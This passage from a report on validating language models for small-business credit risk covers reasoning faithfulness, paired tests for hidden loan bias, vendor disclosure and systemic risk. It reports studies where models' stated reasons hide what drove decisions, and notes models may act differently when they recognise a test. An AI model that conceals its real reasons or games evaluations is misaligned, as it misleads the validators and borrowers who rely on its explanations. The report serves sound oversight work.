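Researchers test this by planting a hint and checking whether the model acknowledges using it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to twelve reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, with hints such as a user's apparent preference or information in the question's metadata. When a hint changed an answer, the reasoning acknowledged its influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). Training method predicted this rate better than model size did.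 Earlier studies had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Even the best of these models failed to mention a decisive hint about one time in ten. But loan files contain nothing like a hint planted in an exam question, and newer models may do better or worse. The rates vary too widely for a bank to assume one for its own model.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models, mostly from 2025, decided 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A language model read a few sample applications and proposed factors that might affect a decision. The researchers' system then wrote two versions of each application that differed only in one of those factors, and compared the decisions. The researchers flagged a factor if it shifted approvals significantly and the tested model cited it in its reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases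 where the decision changed. The table shows some of these shifts.

| Version of the application that the model favoured | Model | Increase in approval rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 |
| Proficient English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 |

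Two applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude rejected one, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A credit officer reading either explanation alone would probably have found it sensible. Across all applications where religion changed Claude's decision, only 12.4% of responses gave it as a reason.

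The rewriting may have changed more than the intended factor, although a quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors. The method also depends on a person or model suggesting the right factor to test. In a test on a model secretly instructed to favour or disfavour certain factors, the method caught 85% of the planted biases. It needs no access to the model's internals, so a bank could run it on a rented model.

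Some validators might ask the model which inputs affect its predictions. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four small open models on bankruptcy, loan and licence data, comparing each answer with the input's measured effect on the model's predictions. On average, the two agreed for 25% to 57% of inputs, depending on the model and the prompt, when guessing would give 33%. The researchers think the models based their answers on the inputs' names, such as "cash" or "profit", rather than on how the models used the figures.

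That result is weaker than it looks, because the models predicted bankruptcy poorly, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, and the question was ambiguous. It asked whether an input had a positive or negative "impact" on the task. A model could easily have answered "positive" for cash because cash is good for a company, even though it lowers the chance of bankruptcy.

The measured effects in that study were SHAP values. SHAP, a standard tool for conventional machine learning, estimates how much an input contributes to a prediction by replacing it with values from other cases, in many combinations with the other inputs. The Bank of England's slides warn that SHAP and two other popular methods, LIME and partial dependence plots, assume that inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true of real data. A firm's turnover, for example, tends to rise with its number of staff. If the method replaces one and keeps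 the other, it may test the model on a firm with ten million in sales and no employees.

The slides compare these methods' rankings with the true order of importance in test data. In several cases, the input ranked second was really 35th. The slides conclude that the methods are "likely to mislead" about how a model behaves. That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because a validator can group related inputs and measure their joint effect. But grouping is harder for a language model, because its inputs are passages of text that overlap in meaning.

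Another obstacle is the number of model calls needed to explain each decision. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) applied SHAP to language models that rated loans from the US platform LendingClub. With 21 inputs, four random orderings and five background cases, explaining one borrower took about 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls. At that rate, the lender would need 880,000 calls for its 2,000 firms, and more if it treated paragraphs as inputs as well as figures.

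However, the guidance already accepts other evidence where checking the theory is impractical. Tests like those of Arcuschin and colleagues are well suited to providing it. For example, a validator can double the debt in 200 files and check that the PD rises, or rewrite the owner's statement in plainer English and check that the PD stays the same. Bhattacharyya and colleagues similarly think that explaining a generative model as a whole may require "a paradigm shift" in what explanation means, and suggest behavioural tests as a possible way forward.

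However, paired tests cannot find the lender's bias. If the model subtracts 0.298 from every firm's log-odds, the shift is the same for both versions of a file and cancels out in the comparison. Paired tests can also miss a bias that doesn't appear with the prompt tested. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a Gemma model approved 27.27% of mortgage applications with typically White names and 27.13% of identical ones with typically Black names, a difference well within chance. If the model's internals are still biased, as the paper's title suggests, a different prompt or task could cause that bias to affect its decisions.

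The loss of theory matters little for signed bias in the existing portfolio, because outcomes are better evidence there. It matters more where the bank has no outcomes. A scorecard developer can argue that debt makes firms fragile in any recession, which gives some reason to trust the scorecard in the next one. A validator has no equivalent argument for a language model and can rely only on how it has behaved on the files tested so far.

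### What vendors disclose

Sullivan & Cromwell describes the current US expectations for vendor models as streamlined, but they would still be hard to meet for a large language model. One expectation is that the bank understands the development data, which developers rarely disclose in any detail.

*Responsible Innovation* (2025) observes that traditional MRM often works poorly for third-party models because banks can see little of their workings or training data. It reports that institutions are relying more on monitoring and repeated validation after launch. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add a literature review, in which bank staff collect published evidence of the underlying model's strengths and weaknesses for the intended use. Such a review takes few resources, but staff would find little about lending.

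Full disclosure of the training data would help less than the guidance implies. A validator can check the roughly 396,000 loans in the LendingClub data for missing defaults or unusual years. But according to AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, the developers of Qwen 2.5 trained it on 18 trillion tokens. Nobody at a bank could review that much text, and nobody knows how to work out from it whether the model will estimate a bakery's probability of default at 3% or 4%.

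Developers usually publish a model card or system card with each major release, describing intended uses, benchmark scores and safety tests. These cards are unlikely to compare the model's estimated probabilities of default with actual defaults, because the developer has no loan book to test the estimates on.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also tell companies that build systems on a model about its intended tasks, its design, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. They have to give fuller technical documents only to the authorities, on request. Developers of most open-source models don't have to provide documentation, but they must still publish the summary.

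These duties apply whether the borrower is a person or a company, unlike the Act's rules on credit scoring. A European lender that builds its own PD system on a rented model should therefore be able to ask for the information. It would learn roughly where the training text came from, but not the direction of the bias. The information could help the lender judge whether two vendors' models are likely to share errors and whether old loan files are safe to use in a back-test.

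More than a general account of the training data, a bank needs to know when those data end, when the served model changes, and whether the provider adds hidden instructions. A validator can measure most of what else the bank needs to know from the model's outputs. The guidance would fit language models better if it called for those three facts and allowed strong outcomes analysis to make up for data that the vendor withholds.

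### Tests that do not resemble real use

Language models can behave differently when they recognize a test, so good results on validation files may not carry over to real loans. An ordinary scorecard cannot treat test files differently, because it applies the same formula to every borrower.

Even without such recognition, test files are often too tidy. The Bank of England's slides warn that developers frequently test models on clean, carefully selected data and then deploy them where data are noisy or people try to manipulate the result. The tests therefore overstate how well the models will perform. A lender's real files include blurred scans, missing pages and business plans that a consultant has polished.

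The principle that a bank should test a model under the conditions of its use already covers both problems. The validator can draw random files from recent applications, keep their original format and send them through the live system, with nothing in the prompt to mark them as tests. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also recommend checking whether the development and production systems give the same output for the same prompt and settings. The shadow run is a better test because its files are real applications. If its PDs differ from those on similar validation files, the bank should rely on the shadow run and find out why they differ.

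### One bias in many places

Suppose the lender uses the same language model to score applications, estimate provisions and choose which existing borrowers to monitor closely. A vendor's update lowers every log-odds by 0.147. The lender approves more high-risk firms, sets aside less money for losses and monitors fewer borrowers closely. Each of the three model owners sees a modest change, perhaps within tolerance, but all three errors affect the same loans.

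The US guidance partly covers this in its passage on aggregate risk. The Bank of England similarly notes in its slides that uses of the same AI technique in several portfolios may each seem minor but add up to something more complex or important. The OCC's November framework is less strict. It may help a bank trace how an AI risk spreads between functions, but the OCC describes it as "not inferring any requirement to aggregate" that risk. A national bank could therefore assess each of the three uses separately without departing from the framework.

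Neither approach covers errors that banks share. Suppose ten lenders like the one in the example each have 2,000 loans and a forecast that is off by 20 defaults. If their errors were independent in direction, the combined forecast would typically be off by about 63 defaults, because some errors would cancel. If all ten used the same model and prompt, the combined forecast would be 200 defaults too low. A supervisor who examined one lender might find its extra loss of 450,000 a year immaterial and would have no reason to connect it with losses at the other nine.

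A bias toward overstating risk would harm borrowers more than a bias toward understating it. If one lender overstates the risk of lending to restaurants, a sound restaurant can go to another lender, but if every lender in town rents the same model, they may all turn the restaurant down.

Officials have started to pay attention to dependence on a few AI suppliers, though mainly for reasons other than bias. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), chaired by Andrew Bailey, monitors financial risks that could spread across borders. In August 2026, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) discussed the risks of frontier AI and warned of a disorderly market correction. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bailey told firms to prepare for disruption that hits several of them, or a technology they share,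 at the same time. The concern about shared technology was cyberattacks. A shared bias could go unnoticed for years, unlike an attack that stops a service, which is obvious within minutes.

In October the FSB followed with twelve sound practices for adopting AI. *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (DIGIT, 2026) describes them as a framework to strengthen governance at financial institutions, and *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) notes that they are also meant to support the resilience of the financial system. Practices that each firm applies to itself can limit the damage from a shared failure, for instance by giving every firm a fallback, but they cannot by themselves reveal that many firms have the same error.

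The Bank of England has come closest to the lending problem. Breeden and Woods (2026), two of its deputy governors, listed the AI Consortium's topics in an April letter to UK ministers about their work on AI. The consortium, a group of public and private bodies that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set up in 2025, is studying concentration among third-party model providers, the spread of AI into credit risk assessment and trading, and how AI might speed up contagion between markets. It was due to report in 2026.

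Supervisors could detect some shared biases with tools they already have. European banks report their PDs and default rates for approved capital models. If each report also named any language model used to produce a PD, and its version, supervisors could check whether banks using the same version erred in the same direction. This would not cover small lenders outside the capital rules, which may be the most likely to rent a model and use it without modifying it.

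### Proposals for reform

The most popular proposal is to extend model risk management. Breeden and Woods call the PRA's principles technology-agnostic and plan to build on them. Most of the firms at their roundtables saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. In the United States, the Consumer Bankers Association told the White House's science office that the old guidance remained "an effective foundation" as banks adopted AI, but asked for clarification (CBA, 2025). Six months later, the agencies replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative AI.

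The Wells Fargo account shows that extending the frameworks to language models is practical, but the extension could miss biased probabilities. The account concentrates on systems that write text, such as summaries of customer calls. It describes tests for invented facts, offensive language, completeness and fluency, and calls for a qualified person to review every output before anyone uses it in a decision. None of those tests would detect a probability of default that is one percentage point too low, and the reviewer would probably miss it too. Extended rules would have to keep the existing comparison of predictions with outcomes for any system that produces a probability.

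A second approach relies on third-party rules and other existing law. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, argues that a generative system for loan decisions is no less regulated than before the US exclusion, because rules on fair lending, suppliers and cybersecurity still apply. It accepts that banks no longer have a single framework for defending a model. The opinion article in American Banker also looks to existing functions, from procurement to internal audit, and says banks should be able to name one person accountable for each AI agent in a critical process.

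Third-party rules cover a supplier relationship from planning and due diligence through the contract to termination. They are well suited to setting notice periods, fixing model versions and limiting undisclosed changes. But a vendor can meet every term of its contract while its model understates defaults. A lender with 2,000 loans also has little power to negotiate with a large AI company, so these rules work better if regulators or groups of banks agree on standard terms.

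Others want assurance to start with the developer. In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* called for internal evaluation, independent assessors and government testing, which should be compulsory before the release of the most advanced models. Testing once at the source is more efficient than having thousands of customers repeat the work. That argument doesn't depend on Microsoft's motives, although the company sells AI services and common rules would also bind its competitors.

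However, the proposal concerns dangerous capabilities and loss of control, so its tests would not cover small-business credit. A developer could add a general calibration test that also reports the direction of the errors, which would be useful to many customers. That test still could not certify the lender's probabilities of default, because the bias also depends on the lender's prompt and borrowers.

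Shared industry tests would fill part of that gap. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes fixed sets of cases with trusted answers, checks for bias, and tests that staff repeat after every change. It is designed for individual software products, but a group of banks could maintain a set of cases together, as derivatives dealers do when they run their capital models on common portfolios. In Britain, firms can already try out AI with the FCA through the Supercharged Sandbox and AI Live Testing. Most firms at the roundtables saw no case for the Bank or the PRA to add its own sandbox.

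For signed bias, the main benefit of sharing is more data on defaults. With an asset correlation of 0.02, the lender needed about eight years of outcomes to detect its bias reliably. Ten similar lenders in regions with separate economies would produce ten years' worth of outcomes in one year if they all used the same model version and prompt. With a correlation of 0.12, they would still need four to five years, and the vendor would probably have retired the model by then. Pooling also measures only the bias the lenders share, so each would still have to check its own borrowers.

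A shared set of test loans has to stay secret. If the files or their outcomes leaked into training data, later models would do well on the test without being better at lending. The banks would need to add new loans and retire old ones every year, and someone would have to test models on the set without giving vendors a copy. A supervisor or a credit bureau is better placed to do that than any single bank, because both already hold confidential data on borrowers from many lenders.
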